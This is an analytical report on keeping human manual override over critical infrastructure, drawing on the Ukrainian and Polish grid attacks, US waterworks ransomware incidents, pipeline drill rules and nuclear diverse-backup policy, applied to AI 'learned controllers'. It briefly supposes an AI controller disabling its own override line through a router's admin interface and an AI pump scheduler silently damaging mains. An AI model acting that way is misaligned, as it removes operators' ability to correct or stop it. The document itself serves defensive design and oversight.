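In the United States, Assante, Tim Roxey of NERC and Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory were already arguing for simpler controls. Their 2015 paper, *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, proposed more staff and non-programmable backup controls for the most vital parts of the grid. One of them recalled the kind of employee they had in mind, a man called Fred who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when told to.

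In June 2016, four senators led by Angus King and Jim Risch introduced a bill along these lines, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. They called their approach "retro" and argued that an attacker on the other side of the world cannot operate a device that works only when someone physically touches it. The argument is sound, but the owner loses remote control of the device too. The sponsors therefore wanted to use such technology strategically, to isolate the grid's most important control systems.

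The idea had critics. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and he preferred better patches and more secure code. Eric Spiegel, head of Siemens USA, said that much of the American grid was old and needed modernising, although he accepted that smarter equipment, which Siemens sells, gives attackers more ways in.

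Thomas's remedy would make an intrusion less likely, but it would not help operators once an intruder has control. It would be even less relevant to a learned controller that made bad decisions without an intruder, because there might be no flaw in the code to patch.

Stacey (2016), a director at Idaho National Laboratory who supported the bill, raised a more practical objection. He told a Senate hearing that a return to large-scale manual control was "unfeasible" because it would give up too many benefits of automation, including the integration of renewable energy, reliable service in rural areas and lower costs from balancing supply and demand. He saw the bill as a chance to do research, not as a step towards limiting new technology. His laboratory stood to do some of that research, but his reading fits the text of the bill.

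The bill set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and volunteer companies would work together to evaluate ways to isolate critical control systems. These included purpose-built controls, physical controls and what the bill, as quoted by Utility Dive, called "analog and nondigital control systems". The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources listed $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The bill did not require any utility to install anything, and the committee noted that it gave federal agencies no new power to regulate.

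The pilot was open only to owners of infrastructure whose failure in a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects, though the final law added makers of critical components. A distribution company the size of those attacked in Ukraine would probably not have qualified.

The bill took three and a half years to become law. The first version received a hearing in July 2016 but went no further. The Senate passed a second version by voice vote in December 2018, too late for the House to act before that Congress ended. The sponsors tried again in January 2019, and in June the Senate passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill. The House approved the defence bill in December by 377 votes to 48, as SecurityWeek reported. The measure became law on 20 December 2019, almost four years after the attack, as section 5726 of the defence act for fiscal 2020. The enacted text,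 which CustomsMobile reproduces, still lists analog controls among the technologies to evaluate.

### From manual backups to cyber-informed engineering

The Department of Energy carried out the law through a task force of volunteers from utilities, manufacturers, universities, national laboratories and government agencies. Over two years, the group evaluated technology and standards for industrial control systems and categorised the systems' vulnerabilities. The department announced in *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) that the standards body ISA and the non-profit MITRE were adopting parts of the work, MITRE for its public list of software and hardware weaknesses.

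The other main product was a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the Department of Energy (2022) says aims to bring cybersecurity into the design life cycle of engineered systems. The department presents all this work as studies, standards and design guidance, and does not claim to have fitted manual controls in substations. The law therefore led mainly to a design method, although its sponsors had promoted it with the example of hand-operated switches.

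In cyber-informed engineering, engineers start from the worst physical result that an attack on their design could cause, then look for ways to prevent or limit it through the design itself, in addition to keeping intruders out. For example, if a pump could burst a water main by running against a closed valve, an engineer could fit a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever command the pump receives. The relief valve would also protect the main from a learned controller's mistake.

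Idaho National Laboratory was already testing a more intensive version of this method in 2016. Stacey described its four phases to the Senate. A company first identifies the event with the worst consequences, then traces which functions and systems are linked to it. Next, its engineers and the laboratory examine whether an attacker could cause the event through those systems. Finally, they change the design or the operating procedures to prevent it. Stacey's example of a worst event was a large part of a utility's customers losing power for eight days or more. The outage in Ukraine lasted six hours, so a company that used this threshold might never have examined an attack of that kind.

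The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) includes manual, process and procedural controls among the measures that engineers can choose in cyber-informed engineering. But a design team can also choose a digital safeguard or a mechanical one that nobody operates. Cyber-informed engineering may therefore make a plant safer without giving anyone a way to take command of it, so a utility that wants an override channel has to specify one.

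The work continues, mostly as guidance and training. *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Tudor, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee that December, says that Idaho National Laboratory is leading implementation of the national strategy by developing engineering tools, standards and educational resources. Several federal agencies also pay for hands-on projects using the more intensive method. Tudor, a director at the laboratory, asked Congress for more research on keeping critical services running during a cyberattack, which the Ukrainian companies had to do in 2015 without a plan.

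The idea of keeping manual switches has survived better among utilities. In *The 'MacGyver Project'*, a 2026 article for the McCrary Institute, Kauffman reports that the industry is developing what it calls Supplemental Operating Strategies for running the grid without its digital systems. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, singled out the "pistol grip handles" that staff can use to open and close substation circuits, and said the country must "make sure we don't lose" the ability to operate this way. Many of these handles are already in place, but a utility can lose one by replacing an old panel with one that has no equivalent.

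## Poland in 2025: serial links required as a barrier

Poland is the clearest documented case of a power industry choosing serial links for protection, whereas the serial equipment in the Ukrainian substations was simply old. Polish electricity distribution operators typically require the connection between their control centre and a wind or solar farm to pass over a serial link, to make it harder for an intruder at the farm to attack the operator's own network.

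On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into at least 30 of these farms and cut them off from the operators. They also reached a heat and power plant through one of the farms, even though that farm had met the serial requirement.

### The requirement and its purpose

A wind or solar farm feeds its power into the grid through a substation called the grid connection point, which is usually unstaffed. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes the usual equipment: an RTU, protection relays, a local screen that shows the state of the site, and a combined firewall and gateway that gives maintenance staff remote access. A main link and a backup link connect the site to the distribution operator's SCADA system, and one of them often runs through a cellular router.

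TAURON Dystrybucja (2022), one of the distribution operators, told owners of medium-sized plants in a briefing that its SCADA system can switch their connection on or off from the operator's side and send wind and solar farms setpoints for power and voltage. The system also receives measurements such as output and wind speed, and the number of turbines ready to run. The link is therefore already a kind of override channel, because the operator can tell the controllers running a farm's turbines to produce less.

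The same link could expose the operator to an intruder at the farm. Over an ordinary network, the intruder could try to contact any computer that answered. A serial link carries only a stream of characters to the device at the other end, which expects messages in DNP3 or IEC 60870-5-101. An intruder who took over the RTU could still send false measurements, but could not use the link to open a session on a control-room computer. CERT Polska says this makes a compromised site less likely to become a direct route into the operator's network.

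The practice isn't universal, since TAURON Dystrybucja also lists IEC 60870-5-104, a version of the protocol for internet-protocol (IP) networks. Serial ports on a controller also don't prove that its owner uses them as a barrier. ENEA Operator's *Linie i stacje elektroenergetyczne średniego napięcia. Telemechanika* (2026), a standard for the operator's own medium-voltage lines and substations, requires at least two RS-232 and two RS-485 ports on each new controller. Yet these controllers communicate with SCADA by digital radio, with a backup over public mobile networks, where they use the IP version of DNP3.

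### Thirty sites out of contact

The attacks came during cold, snowy weather shortly before New Year's Eve. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the RTUs so badly that they stopped working. CERT Polska identifies this as the direct cause of the lost contact with the operators. Every affected farm also had serial device servers, and the attackers left all those they could reach locked and unreachable over the network. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, and at some farms they erased the computer that ran the local screen.

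The farms kept generating power, because the RTU at a connection point doesn't run the turbines. CISA said in an alert quoted by CyberScoop that the system operator "could not control or monitor them by their intended design". If a power line had become overloaded that afternoon, the operator could not have reduced the farms' output in the usual way. Somebody would have had to call the owner, drive to the site or disconnect the farm from the operator's side.

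Accounts of the danger to the national grid differ. A senior minister said at the time that the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record. The transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability, and CERT Polska reports analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The analyses deserve more weight than the minister's early remark, but they cover only those farms in the conditions of that period. A similar attack on many more farms could turn out differently.

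The same attackers tried to erase data at a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the malicious program after it had started on more than 100 machines. The United Kingdom and the European Union have since blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for attempted sabotage of Poland's energy sector.

### The smaller heat and power plant

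In January, Poland's prime minister said that the attackers had hit two heat and power plants (The Hacker News, *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant*, 2026), but the first technical report described only one. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, described the second, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents.

At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, the plant's steam turbine stopped, along with the system that treats water for the plant's own use. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together. According to the staff, the attackers had stopped the controllers and set a password that kept anyone from restarting them or changing their programs. The attackers had also disabled seven serial device servers and three network switches.

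Maintenance work was under way at the time. The plant assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere and decided to treat the stoppage as a possible attack. Its analysis took more than three months.

At about 7:30 a.m., without waiting for a diagnosis, the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of the control programs. The intruder had been active in the plant's network since about 5:30 and remained there until about 10:10, so the repair overlapped with the attack. The repair still worked, the outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

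A utility with a faulty learned controller might be in a similar position, with a machine that has stopped or is behaving oddly and several ordinary explanations for it. The Polish staff could act at once because reloading a program known to work corrects a contractor's mistake as well as an intruder's changes. The equivalent for a learned controller would be a conventional control program that the staff keep on site and can load themselves.

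Staff acted quickly, but the reset erased the logs stored on the controllers, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. Engineers investigating a learned controller would need such records to judge whether the fault could happen again. Copying the logs to a separate computer as they are written would let staff restore the plant without losing the evidence.

The plant's staff also saw too little to recognise the attack. They knew of one stoppage on a day of maintenance, while the national team could compare it with trouble at other sites. Poland is now adding CSIRT Energia, a response team for the energy sector that the transmission operator will set up and run, according to netTG.pl's *Polska energetyka wzmacnia ochronę przed cyberzagrożeniami* (2026). If utilities adopt similar learned controllers from the same supplier, they will need to share reports in this way, because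 a fault that looks like bad luck at one plant may be occurring at several.

### How the attackers got around the serial link

The route to the plant started at one of the wind farms. Its RTU communicated with the distribution operator through a cellular router on a private mobile network that the operator manages for this purpose.

The router had two connections to the farm. One was a serial link to the RTU, as the operator required. The other was an Ethernet connection to the farm's own network, which let technicians configure the router through its administrative interface. The operator had set no requirements for that interface. The attackers already controlled the firewall that managed the farm's network, so they could reach the router, and through it the mobile network, without sending anything over the serial link.

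A second weakness let the attackers move from the wind farm to the heat and power plant. Devices on the private mobile network could contact one another, even though a wind farm has no obvious reason to contact such a plant. The plant used one of these devices, a controller on its site, to communicate with the distribution operator, and that controller was also connected to the plant's control systems.

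CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach a control network through a private mobile network. It surveyed organisations that use such networks and found the same configuration was common in Poland. It believes many networks in other countries have it too.

An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the cable between the RTU and the router, but whoever controls a router's administrative interface can decide what the router does with its traffic. The same is true of switches and serial device servers. This matters for any override channel that passes through such equipment. For example, a utility might give its operators a separate line to a pumping station run by a learned controller, but connect the administrative interface of the line's router to the controller's network for convenience. An intruder on that network, or the controller itself if it had enough access,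 could then disable the line through the router.

A rule for override channels should therefore cover every interface on the equipment at both ends. One cautious arrangement would allow changes only through a console port inside a locked cabinet. The serial console is poor at operating a breaker but would suit this task well. However, a technician would have to visit the site for each update, and a utility with hundreds of sites might put updates off.

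CERT Polska recommends that operators of private mobile networks prevent connected devices from contacting one another. It advises plants to treat such a network as untrusted, and to trust it no more than the internet if they cannot check its configuration. It also advises them to allow only the connections they need, monitor those connections, and include the private network in their security tests. The word "private" may have been part of the problem, since it refers to limits on who can subscribe and does not mean that the other subscribers are safe.

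### The link as an override

The Polish link was separate from other traffic only along the few metres of cable between the RTU and the router. The router was connected to both the farm's network and a shared mobile network. Other farms may have had even less separation. CERT Polska explains that sites use serial device servers to provide a serial interface where the operator requires one. The attackers reached these devices over the farms' own networks. Both arrangements would fail the Australian standard for physical separation, which rules out shared routers and similar equipment.

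Reach was the more serious failure, because even a perfect link cannot command a destroyed RTU. In Ukraine, an RTU behind a broken converter could still work, so replacing the converter might be enough to restore remote control. The Polish operators also had to wait for working RTUs. A backup link does not help in this case if it ends at the same RTU as the main link, so a utility that pays for two links to a learned controller's site should check whether both depend on the same device.

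The operator might still be able to disconnect a farm from outside. TAURON Dystrybucja's briefing describes switching on the operator's side of the connection, and a breaker there with its own controller would not need the farm's RTU. Neither incident report says whether the operators could do this at the attacked farms. The method is crude because it cuts off all of the farm's power when the operator may only want to reduce it. But it would work whatever the farm's software was doing, so it is a useful last resort for a generating site under a learned controller. It would not suit a waterworks, where disconnecting the site could stop the water supply.

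The question of whose commands take priority hardly arose at the farms, because the attackers had left nobody with remote control through the RTUs. It did arise at the heat and power plant, where the intruder's password locked staff out of their own controllers until they reset them. A factory reset is a kind of override available to anyone who has the equipment and a good backup, and a utility buying a learned controller should make sure it can still do one. It would lose that ability if only the supplier could reset the system, or if the system downloaded its settings again from a remote server after a restart.

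The plant began recovering within about half an hour of the stoppage, helped by staff who could respond promptly. Recovery at more than 30 unstaffed farms was a much larger job because each had damaged equipment. CERT Polska does not say how long remote control was out. The delay did little harm because the farms kept generating safely without supervision. A learned controller that drives equipment directly might leave its operators less time.

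There is less evidence about rehearsal and testing. The plant's staff had usable backups and knew how to load them, but the published account doesn't mention whether they had rehearsed this. The farms used their telecontrol links every day, which would have revealed a broken cable or a failed modem, but not whether the links worked as a barrier. To find the gap at the router, someone would have had to start from the farm's network and look for a way around the serial link, as the attackers did.

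ENEA Operator's standard requires a remote/local switch that reports its position to the control centre, and a battery that allows ten cycles of opening and closing in the 24 hours after the charging supply fails. These requirements are a better guide to whether a crew could take over the equipment than the number of serial ports is.

### What the barrier may have prevented

The operators introduced the serial requirement to protect their own networks, and neither report describes an intrusion into a control centre. The attackers were inside at least 30 farms, but CERT Polska identifies only one from which they reached the private mobile network, which they then used to attack another of its users. This is what one would expect if the barrier had worked at most of the farms.

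The outcome would be the same if the attackers had never tried to reach a control centre, since they could damage the equipment at the farms without access to the operators' computers. Another defence between the mobile network and the SCADA system may also have kept them out. The reports do not contain enough information to choose between these explanations, and they do not give the number of attacked farms that used a serial link along the whole route.

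The attackers also destroyed much of the evidence. They reset the firewalls at all the farms, and the investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. At the heat and power plant, the attackers damaged the controller they had entered through. The investigators reconstructed the route mainly from mobile network records, the plant's network logs and an event list that survived in the wind farm's router. They could not establish how the attackers first gained access to that router, so part of the account is a well-supported inference.

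Even so, operators would do better to keep their serial links and close the gap at the router than to replace the links with ordinary network connections. Those connections would give an intruder at a farm a direct route towards the control centre, and the gap would remain open. Closing it costs little compared with replacing equipment at every site.

A similar barrier could limit the damage from a learned controller at a remote site. If the controller's only connection to the control centre were a serial link that accepted only measurements and a few kinds of status message, an intruder who took over the controller would find it hard to reach the centre's other systems. But the link would not check whether the measurements were true. A learned controller that misjudged a reservoir's level could report the wrong figure in a valid message, and the operators would have no reason to step in.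 To catch the error, they would need a second sensor that reports to them by a route the controller cannot change.

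## Running waterworks and pipelines by hand

A water operator who doubts the tank level on the screen can often drive out and read a gauge. Water and gas utilities also have more time for this than electricity companies, because they store some of what they deliver. A water tower keeps supplying a town after the pumps stop, and a long gas pipeline holds enough compressed gas to keep deliveries going for a while. Since 2023, several American waterworks have switched to manual operation after attacks on their control systems. Many American pipeline companies must by law prepare for manual operation and test their plans every year.

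### What the staff have to do

At a waterworks, a pump's starter panel often has a switch with hand, off and automatic positions. In the automatic position, the PLC starts and stops the pump. In the hand position, the pump runs until somebody switches it off, so a person has to watch the water level and stop the pump before the water tower overflows. The motor's overheating protection normally still works because it is wired into the starter, but a limit that exists only in the PLC's program may no longer apply.

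Chemical dosing needs more attention. A controller normally adjusts the chlorine feed as the water flow changes. Without the controller, staff set the feed pump to a fixed rate, test a sample and correct the rate, repeating this whenever the flow changes. They also operate the valves used to clean the filters. US drinking-water rules let larger plants that treat surface water replace a broken chlorine monitor with hand samples every four hours, but only for five working days. Somebody therefore has to be there at night as well. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time employees can cover.

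On a gas pipeline, the same kind of work is spread over hundreds of kilometres. Staff at the compressor stations, which push the gas along, start and adjust the machines from local panels, while others travel to valves along the route. The control room has to work out the state of the whole line from their reports. In its answers to companies' questions, the US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA (2018), lists voice, radio, messaging and fax as ways for staff reading gauges on site to report to the control room. It also mentions dial-in polling of field equipment, the kind of slow link that utilities built with modems and serial ports.

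Some manual operation is routine. When the regulator issued its control-room rules, it noted in the Federal Register (2009) that some control rooms operate equipment through SCADA while others send people to do it. Companies that send people keep their field crews in practice without drills.

The loss of output depends on how close to full pressure a company tries to run the line. PHMSA allows anything from reduced operation to full pressure if the company's staff and communications can support it. A cautious company would presumably lower the pressure to leave a margin for error, because it would get a reading every hour instead of every few seconds. It may also lose automatic leak detection, which often relies on SCADA data, so manual operation can make a pipeline less safe as well as less productive.

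A waterworks' main costs are labour and electricity. Andy Bochman, one of the three men who argued for simpler grid controls in 2015, now works for the water consultancy West Yost. His *AI Guardrails #1* and the paper that follows it describe AI systems that would cut energy costs by 20 to 30% through better pump schedules. If that figure is right, a utility would lose roughly that saving whenever it switched such a system off. Most could afford this for a week, but the extra cost would discourage long drills.

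### Waterworks under attack

On 25 November 2023, attackers took over the controller of a booster station that maintains water pressure for two townships near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The water authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation. CISA said at the time that there was no known risk to the drinking water or the supply. This was a small test of manual operation, since the rest of the authority's network was still working normally.

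On 22 September 2024, attackers hit the primary server of the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas. The city manager said that the supply was safe and uninterrupted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Incident Affects Arkansas City Water Treatment Facility* (2024). The local Cowley Post reports that, to keep the plant running without the server, the city staffed it around the clock, paid overtime, and brought in retired operators and others from outside.

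In Minot, North Dakota, staff found ransomware at the water treatment plant on 14 March 2026. They read gauges by hand for about 16 hours until a replacement server was ready, according to StateScoop's report on the city's letter to the FBI. City officials said in The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack* that the plant kept running and the water was safe throughout.

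The largest set of cases came in July 2026, when attackers targeted at least 30 municipal water facilities in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant on Monday 27 July. Fortune (2026) reports that this left only the water in the tower, and that the city asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff noticed that the well was malfunctioning, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds enough water for two days.

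Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Its staff disconnected the devices from the cellular network and operated them manually. The city had restored communications by Tuesday afternoon, so the worst of the disruption did not last long. But 16 sites is a lot for crews to visit, and a sewage station can overflow if nobody reaches it in time.

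Most of these assurances come from city officials, who have an obvious reason to reassure residents. Still, none of the accounts reports unsafe water, and only Braham's mentions a request to save it. The cities were small or medium-sized, their pumps and pipes were undamaged, and the longest manual period with a published length, Minot's, lasted less than a day. These cases are good evidence that a town can run its water system by hand for a night, but they offer little evidence about whether a large city with dozens of pumping stations could find the many more people it would need.

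"Manual" also means different things in these reports. In Minot it mainly meant reading gauges. In Braham, staff restarted the plant by restoring a backup, much as the Polish heat and power plant did. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* reports that the city then kept the plant off the internet and its two-person public works department ran it on site, which the mayor contrasted with running it remotely. A plant's PLC can still start the pumps after remote control is cut off, which is much less work for staff than operating every pump and valve by hand. This arrangement may also suit a utility with few staff that has switched off a learned controller.

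### How many utilities could still do it?

Bochman writes in *AI Guardrails #3* that some water utilities can still run in fully or nearly manual mode for extended periods, an ability he says the electricity industry lost long ago. He tells water utilities to protect that ability before they adopt AI.

The incidents support the first half of the claim for periods of about a day. For longer periods, Bochman gives no count of utilities and no record of drills. The second half is too sweeping. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015, and the American companies in the FERC study expected that they could restart their networks without SCADA, though neither case shows that a heavily automated grid could run by hand for long.

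Bochman's own account of the workforce gives a reason for doubt. He writes that many organisations expect 30 to 40% of their staff to retire within a few years, and he cites estimates that capacity for field inspection and operations could fall by 30 to 50%. He gives these figures second-hand, in a paper about why utilities will feel pressure to buy AI, so I would treat them as a sign of the trend rather than a forecast for any one utility. Still, a decline is plausible, and it matters more for manual operation than for most other work because the people leaving know why a particular pump station behaves oddly or why somebody set a valve in an unusual position. Much of that knowledge may never have been written down.

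Arkansas City shows how a utility can lose the skill of running its plant by hand without noticing at first, because it can still telephone recently retired operators in an emergency. Ten years later, many of them will be too old to help or will have moved away, and their replacements may have spent their whole careers with the automation switched on. A utility that relies on retired staff to get through an attack should take that as a warning that its current staff may not be able to run the plant by hand without them.

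Braham's plant is simple and its tower gives staff two days to act, so two people may be enough to run it by hand if both are well and nothing else breaks. If they had to staff the plant continuously, each would work 84 hours a week. Bochman expects small and medium-sized utilities to adopt AI faster than large ones because they are short of staff. They would then depend most on a learned controller and have the fewest people to take over from it.

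Manual skill also helps only if somebody realises it is needed. At Braham, an operator noticed that the well had stopped. Bochman describes a hypothetical AI system that saves energy by running pumps in an order that sends small pressure surges through the pipes. Each surge is within normal limits, but together they wear out the joints until a main breaks in the second year. The staff could have taken over at any time before then, but had no reason to. For this kind of failure, Bochman relies on physical limits, such as a maximum chemical feed rate that no software can exceed.

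He also proposes exercises: a day without SCADA, a week without power and a month without AI. These are a consultant's suggestions, but the law already requires pipeline companies to do something similar.

### The yearly test on pipelines

The United States has two nearly identical control-room rules for pipelines, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as petrol and diesel. In both, "controller" means a person in the control room. The liquids rule, as it stood in August 2026 in eCFR's *Control room management*, includes several duties related to manual operation.

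| Duty | How often |
|---|---|
| Test and verify the internal communication plan for operating the pipeline manually | Once each calendar year, at most 15 months apart |
| Test any backup SCADA system | Once each calendar year, at most 15 months apart |
| Look for safety-related readings that staff have left on forced or manual values for too long | Once each calendar month |
| Compare SCADA displays with the equipment itself | After equipment is added or moved, or another change affects safety |

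Slides from PHMSA show that the gas rule uses the same words for the first two duties. Many gas companies are exempt, however. According to PHMSA, the testing duties do not apply to a company whose activities are limited to a distribution network with fewer than 250,000 service connections, a transmission line without a compressor station, or both. A small town's gas supplier may therefore have no federal duty to rehearse, even if its staffing resembles Braham's.

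PHMSA reads the first duty more broadly than its literal wording, which covers only a communication plan. It expects the test to confirm that the company has enough people, procedures and means of command to run safely by hand. The test should check that qualified staff reach the sites in time, and it should exercise the decisions that managers would have to make. A company has to try a representative sample of the equipment and processes, but it doesn't have to operate every valve.

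Under the guidance, a company that doesn't intend to keep pumping after a catastrophic SCADA failure needs only procedures to shut the line down under control and monitor its condition. This is sensible for many pipelines, because fuel in a stopped pipe usually stays where it is. Stopping is riskier at a waterworks, because if the pressure in the mains falls too far, fire hydrants stop working and dirty water can leak in through cracks. A learned controller at a waterworks therefore needs a fallback that keeps the water moving, while on some pipelines a safe stop would do.

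The duty to test backup SCADA is a weaker model for override because a backup can be just a redundant server, which could fail along with the first if both run the same software on the same network. However, PHMSA also expects companies to practise handing control back to the main system. A utility that had taken over from a learned controller would likewise need to know how to return control to it without jolting the pumps.

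Two lesser duties are worth copying. The first is the monthly search for readings left on manual values, which is needed because people forget to remove overrides. A pressure value that a technician typed in during maintenance looks like a live measurement weeks later. The second is to define who may overrule the person at the control desk and what qualifications they need. If nobody may, PHMSA says the company should put that in writing. A utility with a learned controller could similarly document who may take command from the controller, so that nobody has to settle the question during an emergency.

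### Colonial Pipeline

The best-known dispute about these rules concerns Colonial Pipeline, which falls under the liquids rule because it carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel, from Texas to the New York area. On 7 May 2021, ransomware struck the company's business computers. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline as a precaution and began restarting it on 12 May. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and many filling stations in the south-eastern states ran out. While the main system was down, Colonial ran one line between North Carolina and Maryland under manual control for as long as it had fuel to send.

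A year later PHMSA issued a notice of probable violation and proposed penalties of nearly $1 million for several alleged failings. The main charge, which the law firm Vinson & Elkins quotes in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, was that Colonial had failed to prepare and test its communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. The regulator said this left the company unready for a manual restart, and that its "ad-hoc approach" could have increased the risk to the pipeline's integrity. These were allegations that Colonial could contest, not findings.

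Colonial defended its response, pointing out that it had restarted the pipeline in five days and had run parts of it manually before then.

PHMSA's guidance lets a company plan only for a shutdown, so Colonial did not have to be able to run its whole pipeline without SCADA. But the rule still requires a yearly test of the communication plan, and its text makes no exception for companies that prefer to shut down. Staff also have to monitor a stopped pipeline and report to someone. Once Colonial chose to run one line by hand, the guidance called for a reliable means of monitoring and operating it. If the plan was untested at those six places, the company was relying on its staff to work out the details during the emergency. They may have done so well, as the Ukrainian crews did, but one good result doesn't show that the plan was sound.

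Colonial could stop its pipeline quickly, but restarting it required difficult decisions. A utility can likewise disconnect a learned controller in a moment, but may then find that nobody has agreed who will set the pumps, which readings to trust or when it is safe to reconnect the controller.

### What a drill adds to a port

An old serial port on an RTU may work and still be useless in an emergency because the cable is missing, the password has changed, or the only technician who knew the commands has retired. A drill reveals these problems, which an inventory of ports would miss, while there is time to fix them. PHMSA tells companies to correct the problems promptly and to check at the next drill that the correction worked.

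It also tells them to run the drill without equipment that would probably be unavailable in a real emergency. Following this condition achieves much of what the separation test is for. Crews who coordinate a drill over the company's internet telephones will learn little about working when the network is down. A drill without those telephones shows whether the company's radios reach every valve site.

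Dial-in polling is more reliable when staff use it regularly. If a company includes its modems in the yearly test, staff know which sites answer, how long the readings take and who has access, and the company has a reason to keep the line secure. Staff can't count on a forgotten modem, even if it's the same model, because nobody has compared its readings with the gauge on the pipe.

A yearly drill may last a few hours, on a date everyone knows, with the best people on shift and only a sample of the equipment. That is enough to find a missing cable or a radio dead spot, but not to show whether two people can keep a plant running by hand for a month, as Braham's staff might have to if their automation stayed off. A utility could learn more by holding the drill on an ordinary night shift without its most experienced operator.

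## Separate manual controls in nuclear power plants

The separate manual controls in American nuclear power plants are a closer precedent for overriding a learned controller than any serial port. When plant owners began replacing analog protection systems with digital ones, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for displays and manual controls in the main control room that did not depend on the new computers. The NRC was worried about software errors. A plant has several protection computers in case one breaks, but an error in a program they all run could disable them all at once.

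### Why extra copies are not enough

A protection system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. Its designers rely on redundancy, meaning several copies of the same equipment. Suppose each of four computers has a one in a thousand chance of being broken when the plant needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are broken is one in a trillion. That calculation is wrong if they all run a program that mishandles some rare combination of readings, because all four receive much the same readings and will make the same mistake.

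The NRC staff's current guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), describes a common-cause failure as several systems, usually identical, failing for a shared reason. The usual remedy is diversity, which means backing up a system with one of a different design that is unlikely to contain the same error. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) gives the example of an analog system beside a digital one. Many plants have redundancy without much diversity. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, notes that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

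Testing is rarely sufficient proof, because the NRC staff accept it only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. A device with 60 on/off inputs has more than a billion billion input combinations, which would take over 36,000 years to test at a million a second. A learned controller that reads dozens of continuous measurements could not pass such a test. Installing a second copy of the controller would not help, and two models trained on the same data might well fail in the same situations.

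Some software faults also give no warning. In *SECY-22-0076* (2022), a letter to the commission's chair, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists processors that lock up silently and programs that run out of time before processing every safety function.

### How a manual command reaches the equipment

In a typical pressurised-water reactor, sensors send their measurements to computers in several separate divisions, and each computer compares the measurements with set limits. If enough divisions detect a measurement beyond its limit, the system opens breakers, cutting power to the control-rod drives, and the rods fall into the core. To start emergency cooling, the system sends commands to pumps and valves.

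The manual path starts at a control in the main control room. The NRC staff gives the example of connecting it downstream of any equipment that the common-cause failure could affect, which in this design means after the computers and the voting logic. From there, the manual command uses the same breakers, pumps and valves as the automatic one, so a jammed valve would defeat both. Thompson's separate pushbuttons on a substation relay work on the same principle.

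Some designs route both manual and computer commands through a priority module, which selects the one that reaches the equipment if they conflict. Reviewers check that protection functions always take priority. Because both sets of commands pass through the module, the manual path could fail along with the computers if the module had the same flaw.

A single control acts on a whole system or division, so operators don't have to work each valve in turn. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) lists the functions operators must be able to control: the nuclear reaction, heat removal from the core, the amount of coolant, and the isolation and integrity of the containment building.

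The separate displays are as important as the controls. The NRC staff warn that if emergency cooling starts in only one division while the screens show success, operators may take longer to find and correct the problem than if nothing had started. An operator with a separate switch but only the faulty system's screens might never realise the switch was needed.

### The 1993 policy and its revision

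The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a four-point policy on potential common-cause failures in 1993 and approved a revision in May 2023. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* reproduces the original policy, and Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) gives the new version.

| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the design's defences against common-cause failure | The same, in proportion to the system's importance to risk |
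| 2 | Analyse each possible failure under realistic assumptions | Use realistic assumptions, risk calculations or both |
| 3 | Provide a diverse backup if the failure could disable a safety function | Provide one if the failure matters to risk and no other measure is shown to be adequate |
| 4 | Provide independent and diverse displays and manual controls in the main control room | The same, or a different approach with "a commensurate level of safety" |

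The main change allows a plant to omit a diverse automatic backup, even for an important safety system, if it can justify other protection. According to Dorman, who headed the NRC's staff, the old policy had worked but left no room for risk calculations, and both digital design and risk analysis had matured since 1993.

The staff did not think there was enough experience to estimate how often digital common-cause failures happen. Under the current guidance, an applicant can instead assume that the failure happens and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. The failure counts as insignificant if it raises the annual chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the annual chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million. A utility could use this approach for a learned controller, whose failure rate would be at least as hard to estimate.

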